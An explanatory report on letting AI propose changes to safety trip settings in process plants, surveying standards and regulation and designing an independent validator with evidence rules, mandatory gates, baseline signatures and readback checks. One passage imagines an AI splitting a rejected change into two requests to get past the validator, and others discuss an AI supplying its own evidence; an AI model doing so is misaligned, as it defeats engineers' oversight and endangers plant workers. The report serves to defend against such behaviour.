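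If an AI proposes raising the simulated reactor's trip limit from 4.00 to 4.20 bar, re-verifying the changed comparison takes minutes. The impact analysis takes longer because it must cover the second safety function at 4.35 bar, the time the valves need to move, and any alarm that should warn operators before the trip.

A program that only compared proposals with the safety requirements specification would reject every change to a limit, including the useful ones. For example, a proposal to trip at 4.20 bar contradicts the current specification, which gives 4.00. Before such a change can be approved, someone has to decide that the specification should change, and that decision depends on the hazard assessment.

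IEC 61511 also requires functional safety assessments, in which independent people judge whether the work meets the standard. One is mandatory before start-up, and others follow at intervals during operation, for example every five years. Lundteigen estimates that one or two people prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on the visit and interviews, spot-checking the main documents. Under the clause on modifications, engineers may not begin a modification until an assessment is complete and they have authorisation. An AI could easily propose changes faster than people can assess them, which is one reason to have software do some of the assessment.

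### How independent the assessor must be

The required independence rises with the SIL. Guidance from the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives these minimum levels of independence for people who assess safety software (*CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, 2023).

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Highly recommended | Highly recommended (option 1) | Not recommended | Not recommended |
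| Independent department | No recommendation | Highly recommended (option 2) | Highly recommended (option 1) | Not recommended |
| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended (option 2) | Highly recommended |

Where the table has two options, only one applies. IEC 61508 points to the stricter option when the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the team lacks experience with similar designs. A company may choose less independence than the table recommends, but it must record its reasons.

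An independent person is separate from the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources. A large company may have an internal unit that qualifies as an independent organisation, while a small one may need outsiders even for the lower grades of independence. The standard requires this organisational separation, though it does not guarantee independent judgement.

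IEC 61508-3 also has an informal scale for the rigour of evidence. The lowest level, R1, has few or no objective criteria for acceptance, as with tests that rely on judgement. R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as tests with measured coverage. R3 uses systematic reasoning, such as formal proof. The suggested minimum is R1 at SIL 1 and 2, R2 at SIL 3 where available, and the highest available level at SIL 4. On this scale, a validator that relied on another language model's assessment would produce R1 evidence at best, while one with fixed criteria and measured coverage might reach R2.

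### Tools and the harm their errors can do

A proposer or validator that engineers use to prepare a change is a support tool. IEC 61508-3 covers tools for developing and configuring safety systems (IEC, 2010). The standard sorts tools that run outside the safety system into three classes, according to EL-Sayed (2024) in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides from the testing company UL Solutions.

A T1 tool, such as a text editor, contributes nothing to the safety system's code or data. A T2 tool, such as a program that searches code for mistakes without running it, helps with testing or verification. Its errors can leave a defect undiscovered but cannot create one. A T3 tool produces output that can end up in the safety system, directly or indirectly, as a compiler does when it turns source code into machine code.

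A validator that only accepts, rejects or escalates a proposal fits T2. If it also corrected the proposed value, it would fit T3. The proposer probably belongs in T3, because the value it suggests, 4.20, ends up in the controller's data even if an engineer types it in. A supplier could argue that the proposer belongs in T1, which includes design tools that generate no code, but that argument is weak if engineers usually load what the AI suggests.

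The class matters because there must be evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A programming language's definition largely determines a compiler's correct output, but no comparable specification determines which trip limit a language model should propose. The standard also requires engineers to qualify each new version of an offline tool, which is a heavy burden if the provider replaces the model every few months.

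EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 rules for not scaling the requirements for T2 and T3 tools to the SIL and not requiring an analysis of the risks that tools introduce. A T1 tool needs no qualification, even if its errors could affect safety indirectly. Plans for a third edition, as the slides described them in November 2024, address this by combining three factors: whether the tool can introduce an error or only miss one, how much the safety function matters (on a scale from 1 to 4 that appears to follow the SIL), and whether something else will catch the tool's errors. Together, these factors determine the minimum level of confidence required in the tool, also from 1 to 4. For a function at level 3, the draft rules give these results.

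| Tool | Errors caught on its own input or output | Errors caught on later data | Errors not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can introduce an error (a proposer) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Can only miss an error (a validator) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under this draft, a validator that catches the proposer's errors would lower the required confidence in the proposer from level 3 to level 1. The validator would need level 2 unless something else caught the errors it missed. At level 2, the draft highly recommends evidence from the tool's history of use. Level 3 adds the tool's own specification and its verification, and level 4 adds module testing with measured coverage. A language model could hardly meet levels 3 and 4, so plants would have a strong reason to put the effort into the validator.

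These classes apply less directly to a plant than to a controller maker. The 61508 Association's guidance covers the software inside devices and its adjustable settings, but leaves out application programs developed under sector standards such as IEC 61511. A plant can still use the classes to decide how much evidence to require for a tool.

### How IEC 61508 rates artificial intelligence

One table row in IEC 61508-3 covers AI-based fault correction, in which a running system uses AI to anticipate or correct its own faults. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard rates this technique "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The next row gives the same ratings to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its software while running, for example after part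 of the hardware fails.

Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI, which is stronger than the rating "not recommended". By Lundteigen's definition, a maker may still use a measure with that rating if the maker can justify it. Justifying AI would be difficult because IEC 61508 calls for a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. An AI system is hard to read, its specification is partly implicit in its training data, and it may behave unexpectedly if those data were incomplete.

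Neither row covers an AI that suggests a new limit to an engineer and has no part in the running safety system. A plant that let an AI load new limits into a working safety controller would come much closer to dynamic reconfiguration. At SIL 2 and above, the plant would have to justify using a technique that the standard advises against.

No new edition has changed these ratings. Standards retailers still list IEC's 2010 edition as current in 2026. According to the 2024 Indian publication, both rows are under review for future editions.

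### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

That Indian publication is a word-for-word adoption of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, the first international document devoted to AI in functional safety. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It classifies an AI by how engineers use it and how far they can assess its technology.

The levels of use run from A1 to D. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to a plant.

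| Level | Where the AI works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can decide automatically | A neural network that trips the reactor |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | An AI that diagnoses a faulty sensor |
| B1, B2 | Only in development, with or without automated decision-making | An AI that proposes a new trip limit |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An AI that moves the pressure target |
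| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect because of separation | An AI that summarises shift reports in an isolated network |

Modifying a safety system reopens its development, so an AI that only proposes changes to the system's configuration fits level B best. The choice between B1 and B2 is less clear. It depends on whether "automated decision-making of the function" is possible. The finished trip function always acts automatically, which suggests B1. But if the phrase refers to decisions by the AI, an AI that can only propose changes belongs in B2.

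The agents in OperAItor, which can change operating targets but not trip limits, belong at level C. TR 5469's example of that level is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The experiments with operating actions therefore differ from the proposals for safety configurations in classification as well as in what they could break.

The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing safety standards. Those standards only partly cover class II, but further methods can cover the rest. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III. One system can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary code that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely class II or III.

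A large language model probably belongs in class III, although TR 5469 does not classify it. If so, the report provides no way to show that the proposer is safe enough at level B or C. Existing risk-reduction methods apply to all three classes only at level D. The safety case for a change proposed by such a model would have to rely on the checks that follow the proposal. Levels A to C also cover only AI that stops learning before it goes into use, which excludes a proposer that keeps learning from the plant's data.

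TR 5469 describes a safety function without AI that keeps an AI's output within safe limits. This suits operating actions, where the limits are set before the AI acts, but the safety function cannot by itself judge a proposal to change those limits. TR 5469 also suggests anticipating changes to an AI component during development and writing a protocol for how engineers will handle each one. A plant could do the same for configuration changes by agreeing on a permitted range and the necessary tests before receiving any proposal.

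The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, which can set requirements. ISO and IEC have planned three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples. Lundteigen still describes the move from TR 5469 to a formal standard as work in progress, in a text recent enough to cite an industry guideline from 2026.

### European law

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. It covers a plant's machines, such as compressors, conveyors and robots, and the safety components, including software, that manufacturers sell for them. It has the most specific European rules on software that learns in safety functions, although it is not the main law for a chemical reactor's trip system.

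A manufacturer must have a notified body, an outside assessor, assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", even if it follows a harmonised standard. The recitals exclude software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. An AI that proposes a limit but has no part in the running safety function therefore seems not to need this assessment, although the wording is open to dispute.

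Annex III of the Regulation requires machinery to log interventions and the "versions of safety software uploaded" after it goes on the market, and to keep the log available for five years after each upload. If machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy has a software-based safety system, it must also record data on the "safety related decision-making process" and keep the data available for one year. Authorities may ask for either record only to check that the machinery conforms to the Regulation.

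The same annex has requirements closely related to AI-proposed changes. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify the resulting settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. Because this restriction depends on what a modification could cause, approval by software would not make a hazardous setting lawful.

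A change also makes the owner legally responsible as a manufacturer if the original manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for substantial new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. The Regulation includes changes made "by physical or digital means". Many edits to a trip limit would not meet all three conditions, but the owner has to check.

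The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its main duties on high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it lists as high-risk the AI safety components used in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI safety components in products such as machinery are also high-risk when the law governing the product requires a third-party assessment. Chemical works are not on the list, so an AI system there may be high-risk only because of the product it belongs to.

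Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events", and organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 13, a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stop the system, and they must be aware that people tend to rely on it too much.

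These articles make it possible for a person to step in but do not generally require a person to approve each output beforehand. A plant could comply by letting an engineer reverse a change that software had already approved. That would be a poor safeguard for a trip limit, because a wrong limit can stay hidden until the trip is next needed.

For uses on the infrastructure list, the Act exempts an AI that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for an assessment. The supplier of a proposer might claim this exemption, but the claim would be hard to defend if the plant used a number the AI chose, because the exemption depends on the AI not materially influencing the decision.

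The high-risk duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed their start dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machine builders should check their classification in the amended text as well as the date. The 2024 version applied the high-risk duties directly to machinery, where the Machinery Regulation has many of the same requirements.

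### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most direct official advice on language models in industrial plants. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

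The agencies conclude that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They define safety as functional safety, so the warning is about physical harm rather than data security.

The advice is more permissive about AI that only makes recommendations. CISA and its partners suggest putting those recommendations through the plant's existing change management process, where operators and engineers decide. They urge more caution when an AI influences control directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where an AI updates control logic, they call for points at which a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state. They also want plants to limit active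 control by AI without a person in the loop. The advice on active control does not distinguish certified safety systems from ordinary control, so it should not count as permission to let an AI rewrite a trip function.

Several of the practical recommendations suit an AI that proposes changes. A plant can push selected data out of its control network, so that the AI has no permanent access to it. The plant should test the AI away from production equipment first. It should also log the AI's inputs and outputs, with times, and give the AI its own identity in the logs, so that an investigator can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary program. The agencies leave open whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial systems.

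The agencies define AI broadly enough to include conventional control logic and some safety instrumented systems, but their guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. Their warning about safety decisions therefore does not cover every automated decision. It applies directly to a validator that uses a language model to approve or reject changes, while a validator that applies fixed rules is outside the guidance's main focus. All of the guidance is voluntary.

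### A nuclear regulator compared

American nuclear regulation is much stricter. Federal rules require the technical specifications in each reactor's licence to include limiting safety system settings, defined as "settings for automatic protective devices related to those variables having significant safety functions". The nearest equivalent in a process plant is the trip limit.

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a nuclear plant may make some changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It needs approval if a change alters the technical specifications or would, for example, more than minimally increase the likelihood of a safety-related malfunction or make a new type of accident possible. If the 4.00 bar reactor trip were in a plant's technical specifications, raising it to 4.20 bar would need a licence amendment, however good the plant's own checks were. A validator could help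 prepare the application but could not replace the regulator's decision.

The rules of Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, mostly state what safety functions must achieve, and companies show how they meet those requirements. For details, Lundteigen points companies to Guideline 070 from the industry body Offshore Norge, which explains how to apply IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. A Norwegian operator would therefore have more freedom to put a validator into its own change procedure, but would also have to justify it.

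### Where the texts leave approval by software

None of these texts mentions a separate program that approves changes to a safety system. The clearest prohibition is in the American nuclear rules, which reserve certain approvals for the regulator. The Machinery Regulation forbids hazardous changes to safety settings, regardless of who or what approved them. IEC 61511 requires an assessment and authorisation before work starts, so a plant that follows the standard cannot rely on such a program's approval alone.

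IEC 61508-3 discourages using AI within a safety system above SIL 1, and CISA and its partners discourage using language models to make safety decisions anywhere in a plant, but neither imposes an absolute ban.

The texts cover conventional, rule-based validators least. IEC 61508 allows such a program to verify a change if the engineers can justify their choice of tool. But it defines independence in terms of people, departments and organisations, so a program cannot replace the independent person in the table of assessors, even if it shares no code or data with the proposer. A company could use less independence than the standard recommends, but it would have to record a rationale and its assessor would have to accept it.

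Software that rejects changes is much easier to justify under safety standards than software that approves them. Lundteigen describes an ABB safety controller whose programming tool checks configurations against rules that depend on the SIL. Some violations block the download, while others produce a warning that an engineer must acknowledge before loading the program. A configuration that passes still needs the assessment, authorisation and testing that IEC 61511 requires.

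## How does an independent validator decide on a proposed change?

A validator that does more than block known rule violations needs a procedure for deciding, and neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 describes one for software. Research designs that check AI proposals for simulated plants, engineering models and databases contain parts of such a procedure. Engineers at a fusion experiment have designed something similar for real protection settings, without any AI. None of these designs lets an AI change a certified safety system. Their steps would mostly work for such a system too, but nobody has yet shown this in practice.

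### A pressure trip and two changes to it

Take an invented vessel whose pressure must stay below 12.0 bar. In the worst upset, the pressure rises at 0.15 bar per second. The safety function trips at 10.0 bar, but the pressure goes on rising while the filtered signal catches up (1 second), the controller runs its logic (0.5 seconds) and the feed valve closes (4 seconds). A cautious calculation assumes that the pressure rises at the full rate until the valve has closed completely:

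peak pressure = trip limit + rate of rise × (filter lag + logic time + valve time)

With the current settings, the peak is 10.0 + 0.15 × 5.5 = 10.825 bar, which leaves 1.175 bar to spare. The trip has fired several times when nothing seemed wrong, so an AI (the proposer) suggests raising the limit to 11.0 bar and lengthening the filter lag to 5 seconds.

### A request that software can check

A change request has to name the safety function and give each setting's old value, new value and unit, because a program can't evaluate a request like "make the trip less sensitive". The request also needs the reason for the change, the evidence behind it, a way to undo it and the signature of the configuration that the AI started from. The validator can use the exact difference to build the complete new configuration itself and check that, instead of relying on the AI's description.

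*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar record to grade the advice language models give plant operators. Each record contains the proposed action, the AI's diagnosis, the evidence it cites, the checks it has made, its authority, its confidence and a fallback. The framework reports a separate kind of failure when its software cannot parse an answer, because an instruction must be reliably readable before anyone can reliably check it.

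*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires that when an AI agent edits an engineering model, every command that makes a change includes the revision the agent expects to find. This field is easy to include, and it becomes important when two requests are open at the same time.

### Authority

An AI can be right about a trip limit without having permission to change it. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about telephone and data networks, separating what a system can infer from what it can verify and what it may execute.

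ADMITBench defines three levels of authority for the AI. At A0, the AI may explain, set priorities and recommend that someone check or escalate, but it may not issue instructions for the plant to carry out. At A1, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. At A2, it may propose actions from a fixed list within a fixed operating range, and the safety checks still apply. Poor evidence, an abnormal plant state or site policy can reduce the AI's authority during an incident, but the AI cannot increase it by arguing that the situation calls for more. In one test case, on a distillation column, the AI lacks the authority to act directly, and the correct response is to escalate.

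For the vessel, an AI at A0 could only recommend that an engineer look into the false trips. At A1, its request could go forward to a person. A2 would not let it do more, because no sensible operating range includes the trip limit.

Permission should also be narrow. Wang and colleagues tie it to one agent, one task, one set of objects and an expiry time, and an agent that takes over the work needs its own permission. For a trip limit, this means permission to propose a new filter for one function doesn't extend to the function next to it.

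### Format and permitted ranges

The next checks take little computation and catch crude mistakes. *AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes a validator for database settings that uses fixed checks and no language model. It first confirms that the setting exists, since a language model can invent one. It then converts units, compares the value with the allowed range and the hardware's limits, looks for known conflicts with other settings, and checks whether the change needs a restart.

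If the plant allows trip limits from 9.0 to 11.5 bar and filter lags from 0 to 5 seconds, both of the AI's values pass. A trip limit of 40.0 bar or a filter lag of 5 minutes would fail.

Each range covers only one setting, so ranges alone are safe only if even the worst combination of allowed values keeps the pressure below 12.0 bar. If filter lags of up to 5 seconds are allowed, the highest permissible trip limit would be 10.575 bar. A validator using that range would reject a limit of 11.0 bar with the present 1-second filter, although the pressure would peak at only 11.825 bar. The plant must either accept such false rejections or check the settings together.

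A list of known conflicts helps only with combinations somebody has already thought of. Yang and colleagues give an example from the database program PostgreSQL, which does not start if one logging setting is at its minimum while another allows a connection that needs fuller logs. Each value is valid on its own. A system with 100 settings has 4,950 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more settings.

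### Evidence the AI cannot write

The peak pressure also depends on numbers the AI doesn't propose to change, such as the 4 seconds the valve takes to close. If the AI could supply that number and gave 1 second, the double change would pass with a calculated peak of 11.975 bar. The validator must therefore take the closing time from a source the AI cannot edit, such as the record of the last timed test.

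Misra and colleagues want evaluators to base their trust in evidence on its source, regardless of what the model claims about it. They distinguish plant measurements from retrieved documents, user-typed text, out-of-date values and unsupported statements by the model. OperAItor uses the same checks before it sends an action to the simulated plant. Its platform assembles the evidence by recording measurements, alarms, pump states and trends in a ledger whose entries are chained together by checksums, so that later tampering can be detected. The AI may cite ledger entries, but its own diagnosis counts as an untrusted hypothesis and cannot by itself meet a requirement for evidence.

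The validator needs evidence beyond the AI's diagnosis, even though the diagnosis is often the most useful thing an AI provides. Suppose the AI states that sensor noise caused the false trips. If it is right, a slower filter is a reasonable remedy. If the spikes were real surges in pressure, the filter would hide them from the safety function. The trip log can't show which is true because it records only that the filtered signal crossed the limit. Readings from a second pressure sensor at the same moments probably could. If the validator accepted the AI's statement in place of those readings, a single mistaken inference would both produce the proposal and serve as evidence for it.

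A proposal can still be acceptable if the AI's diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. ADMITBench grades the diagnosis separately from the action and requires only that the AI understand the hazard well enough to justify what it proposes. For example, an AI that cannot explain the trips can make an acceptable proposal by asking a technician to compare two sensors. A request for an unsafe filter is unacceptable even if the AI has correctly identified noise.

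The age of the evidence also matters, and how much it matters can depend on the proposed change. At the present limit of 10.0 bar, the valve could slow from 4 seconds to about 11.8 seconds before the peak pressure reached 12.0 bar. At the proposed limit of 11.0 bar, it could slow only to about 5.2 seconds. A three-year-old valve test that is recent enough for the current limit might therefore be far too old to support the change.

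### Invariants and interacting changes

The safety requirements specification supplies the invariant, the condition that every permitted configuration must meet. In this case, the peak pressure must stay below 12.0 bar. The validator puts the complete new configuration into the formula.

| Trip limit | Filter lag | Peak pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 bar | 1 s | 10.825 bar | Current settings |
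| 11.0 bar | 1 s | 11.825 bar | Pass |
| 10.0 bar | 5 s | 11.425 bar | Pass |
| 11.0 bar | 5 s | 12.425 bar | Fail |

The two changes draw on the same 1.175 bar of spare pressure. The higher limit uses 1.0 bar and the slower filter uses 0.6 bar. Either change fits alone, but together they need 1.6 bar. Neither description gives any sign of the other change, and different specialists might well review them, one responsible for process limits and the other for instruments.

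The order of the steps can matter as well as their combined effect. Wang and colleagues project the effect of each action in a plan onto the result of the actions before it, and check the conditions at set points during the plan as well as at the end. Suppose the vessel has a limit of 11.0 bar with a 1-second filter, and the plant wants to move to 10.5 bar with a 5-second filter. The final configuration passes, with a peak of 11.925 bar. But if an engineer loads the filter first, the peak is 12.425 bar until they load the new limit. Loading the limit first avoids this.

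### Predicted consequences

Some effects don't fit in a formula, so a validator may also simulate the change. The optional last gate in OperAItor projects the plant 30 minutes ahead, once with the proposed action and once without it. It rejects an action that takes the process past a protective limit. It also rejects one that reduces the safety margin too far, where

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

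The margin is 1 at the normal operating point and 0 at the limit. The gate takes the smallest margin in each projection and rejects the action if that margin is more than 0.2 lower with the action than without it.

Simulating forward from the plant's current state works for operating actions, which start to affect the plant at once, but a new trip limit has no effect until the pressure rises. If the vessel normally runs at 8 bar, a projection of the next half hour would be identical with a limit of 10.0 or 11.0 bar, so it couldn't help the validator assess the change. For a safety function, the simulation has to start from the upset the function is meant to stop.

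The current settings leave a margin of 0.29 at the peak, and the higher limit alone leaves 0.04. Under the margin rule, the validator would refuse the higher limit because it reduces the margin by 0.25, even though the pressure stays below 12.0 bar. It would allow the slower filter alone, which leaves a margin of 0.14. A plant could adopt such a rule to prevent large single steps, but several smaller steps could still use up the margin because each one is measured from the last. The rest of the example uses only the 12.0 bar limit.

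The proposer also should not control how long the simulation runs. In the double change, the pressure rises above 12.0 bar about 6.7 seconds after it crosses the trip limit. A simulation that stopped after 6 seconds would show 11.9 bar, and the change would pass. Misra and colleagues therefore set the length in the plant's profile, the file of plant-specific rules, where the AI under evaluation cannot shorten it.

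### Why one failed check is enough

ADMITBench arranges its checks in seven tiers, and the first five are mandatory gates. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the double change, assuming the AI has A1 authority and cites a recent valve test and a second sensor.

| Tier | What it checks | Role | Double change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and its references match the plant profile | Mandatory | Pass |
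| T1 | The evidence is available, current and from a valid source | Mandatory | Pass |
| T2 | The record addresses the relevant hazard | Mandatory | Pass |
| T3 | Authority, procedures, reversibility and escalation | Mandatory | Pass |
| T4 | Physical consequences over the fixed period | Mandatory | Fail: 12.425 bar |
| T5 | Usefulness compared with other eligible actions | Ranking only | Not ranked |
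| T6 | A reviewer can reconstruct the decision | Audit only | Recorded |

Only a proposal that passes all five gates receives a score. The weights are 0.15 for evidence, 0.15 for understanding of the hazard, 0.20 for admissibility, 0.30 for consequences and 0.20 for usefulness.

The gates have to come before the score. If the validator used only the score, the double change could earn full marks for everything except consequences and reach 0.70, which would rank it above a clumsy but harmless proposal with 0.60 in every category. Giving failed proposals a zero would be better, but an average could still hide the failure. An AI with nine proposals at 0.90 and one at zero for bursting the vessel would average 0.81. If a failed proposal gets no score, it stays out of the ranking and a reader has to look at it separately.

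The physical reason for this is that each mandatory check covers a hazard that is enough to cause harm by itself. For example, a pressure of 12.425 bar is just as dangerous when the evidence and paperwork are excellent.

Engineers should build uncertainty into a hard limit beforehand, when they can consider how well they know the numbers. With a limit of 12 bar, the validator will still accept 11.99 bar and reject 12.01 bar, and one can reasonably object that the difference has no practical effect on the vessel. But if the validator could weigh the limit against other benefits when deciding on a change, it would start to allow extra pressure in return for fewer false trips.

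The stronger worry is how many checks to make mandatory, since each one could block a sound change. A plant should make a check mandatory only if failing it would be enough on its own to justify refusal. The other checks can go into the ranking. Misra and colleagues also say that the gates only apply judgements that people have written into the plant profile. Their first release covers one reactor and one distillation column, both prepared within the same project, and passing its checks does not authorise any use in a plant.

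### Accept, reject or escalate

A check can also return no answer, for example because a sensor record is missing. In Wang and colleagues' design, the validator keeps two lists for each decision, one of confirmed violations and one of required facts that are still unknown. It rejects the change if there is any confirmed violation, even if other facts are missing. If there are only unknowns, the request waits. The validator accepts the change only if both lists are empty and it can show that it ran every required check.

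That last requirement is needed because a validator with no checks installed would find no violations and no unknowns. In one example, an engineering part has requirements for the width of its cooling channels and the diameter of its mounting holes. If nobody has installed a check for the diameter, the validator has to record the diameter as unknown and may not pass the part on channel width alone. To make this work, people draw up a list in advance that links each requirement to a check and to the facts the check needs. The AI may suggest additions to the list but may not remove anything.

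If a validator needs ten facts to decide and each is unavailable 2% of the time, it will hold up about 18% of sound proposals. The delay usually does little harm because the existing configuration stays in force. But if the current trip limit is a mistaken 40.0 bar and the AI has proposed to correct it, each day of waiting leaves the vessel without the protection of the correct limit. When the validator cannot decide on a request that would repair a safety function, it should therefore pass the request quickly to a person.

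The validator should also escalate when it lacks the authority to decide, such as on whether to revise the specification to allow a limit of 11.0 bar. Even if it accepts a change to a certified safety function, people must still assess and authorise that change.

When the validator rejects a proposal, it can report to the AI which check failed. OperAItor allows up to four proposals for each decision. If none passes the admissibility checks, OperAItor sends no new command, and the control and safety systems continue as before.

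### Two approvals from the same baseline

An AI that has learned that the double change fails might submit its two halves as separate requests. Two engineers could also do this by accident on the same morning. Both requests start from the same baseline configuration, with a 10.0 bar limit and a 1-second filter, and both carry that baseline's signature.

The validator calculates a peak pressure of 11.825 bar with the new limit and 11.425 bar with the new filter, and both changes pass. Reviewers using the same baseline agree, revise the specification and authorise both. An engineer loads the limit in the morning and the filter in the afternoon, and the vessel now has a peak pressure of 12.425 bar. Both calculations were correct when the validator made them, but the one for the filter assumed the old limit, which was no longer in place when the engineer loaded the filter.

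A check at activation, when the change takes effect, prevents this. Each approval is valid only for the baseline signature in its request. When the engineer loads the new limit, the controller's signature matches, so the change goes in and the signature changes. The filter's approval no longer matches, so the system refuses to load the filter and sends it back. The validator rebuilds the request on the new baseline, gets 12.425 bar and rejects it. If the engineer had loaded the filter first, the new limit would have failed in the same way.

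The validator has to compare the whole configuration, not only the old value of the setting that is about to change. The filter request is based on a lag of 1 second, and the lag is still 1 second, so checking that value alone would miss the change in the trip limit, which the request doesn't include.

Wang and colleagues tested a check of this kind on a small local database, and it sent back the change in all 200 runs in which the baseline had changed first. Their check also compares the candidate's outside dependencies and the rules behind the approval. For the vessel, this comparison would catch a new valve test result. If technicians find that the valve now takes 6 seconds to close, the limit of 11.0 bar gives a peak of 12.125 bar, even though the controller and its signature are unchanged.

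The comparison and the loading must also be one indivisible operation. Otherwise two engineers could both find the old signature and then both load their changes. If the equipment cannot combine the two steps, the plant can lock the controller so that only one change is open at a time.

The validator could look for conflicts earlier by testing each request together with those that are approved but not yet loaded. With ten such requests, it would have to consider 1,024 combinations, since the plant might load any subset of them. A simple formula can handle that many. The validator would still miss manual edits, so the check at activation remains necessary.

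### Loading the approved values and no others

An approval is of little use if the controller receives different values from the ones approved. Karkinsky, Van Herck and colleagues designed a way to prevent this for ITER, the fusion experiment in southern France (*Integrated Supervision for Conventional and Machine-Protection Configuration Parameters at ITER*). ITER's interlock functions protect the machine from expensive damage and have targets from SIL 1 to SIL 3. The settings for these functions depend on the planned experiment, so they change often.

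The configuration software requests a random number, the seed, from the protection controller. It combines the seed with the complete set of new values to compute a hash, a checksum that identifies the set. A separate supervisor module then checks whether the plant's current state allows a change, either automatically or by prompting an operator. It also logs the hash, the seed and the time. The hash serves as the approval and reaches the controller through a different interface from the values. This exchange also confirms that the controller, function and hash are correct.

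The controller then waits a limited time for the values. When they arrive, it computes the hash itself and loads them only if the two hashes match. Otherwise it aborts. Because the seed is new each time, an old approval cannot be reused to load the same values again. The controller can also recompute the hash while it runs, to detect values that have changed in its memory.

The design has limits that matter for AI. It assumes a secure network with only known, non-malicious participants, so it offers no assurance against software that tries to bypass it. While the controller waits, it may keep its protective outputs disabled to avoid a false trip. Changing the protection can therefore leave the plant briefly without it, which is one reason for checking the plant's state.

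With a hash of the complete new configuration, one of the vessel's two authorised requests could undo the other. The approved set for the filter request contains a 5-second lag and the old limit of 10.0 bar. If an engineer loads the whole set after the limit has been raised to 11.0 bar, the limit drops back to 10.0 bar. The vessel is safe, but no one notices that the increase has been lost. A plant that wants to avoid both problems needs the signature of the old configuration as well as the hash of the new one.

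### Reading back, testing and rolling back

A message that loading succeeded is weak evidence that the setting changed. Wang and colleagues describe how a design program can report a successful save while the dimension it was supposed to change still has its old value. They require the system to read the actual result and compare it with the request. If the connection fails during loading, the system must find out what happened before it tries again, because the first attempt may have worked. Yang and colleagues likewise check that a new database setting has taken effect before they run any work on the database.

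For the vessel, the system reads the trip limit and the other settings back from the controller and compares them with the approved configuration. Engineers then test the installed function by feeding a rising signal into the sensor input and measuring the time from when the signal reaches 11.0 bar until the valve has closed. This should take about 5.5 seconds. If it takes more than 6.7 seconds, the pressure would pass 12.0 bar in operation, even if the validator had calculated that it wouldn't.

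If the readback or the test fails, the plant returns to the last configuration known to be safe. Yang and colleagues automate this for databases, because some faults pass every earlier check and appear only when a change is applied. Their software repairs the faulty setting or restores the last safe configuration and then confirms the database is running again.

Rollback is harder in a safety system for two reasons. First, a wrong trip limit doesn't cause a stop or slowdown that software could detect, as rejected settings do in a database, so only the readback and the test can prompt a rollback. Second, a partial rollback can be unsafe. Suppose the vessel's trip limit has changed from 11.0 bar with a 1-second filter to 10.5 bar with a 5-second filter, and someone restores only the old limit. The combination is again 11.0 bar and 5 seconds, with a peak of 12.425 bar. A rollback should restore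 the whole configuration and go through the same signature check as any other change.

### When is checking easier than finding?

Checking the double change took one line of arithmetic, but finding a good pair of settings means searching among 160 combinations of sixteen possible limits and ten filter lags. Ten settings with twenty values each would give about ten trillion combinations. The proposer must also work out why the trip fires and what would reduce the false alarms without creating new problems for the operators. The validator only has to establish that the vessel stays safe, not whether 11.0 bar is the best limit. It is therefore plausible for a short, readable program to check a large model that nobody can follow.

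The simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz shows the same difference in effort. Testing one action takes one 30-minute projection. In four scenarios where the distillation column had lost most of its cooling, a separate offline search found no single action, among those it evaluated, that would rescue the plant. A validator that rejected the AI's proposals one after another would not have discovered this, because repeated rejections can mean either that the AI proposes poor actions or that the problem has no solution.

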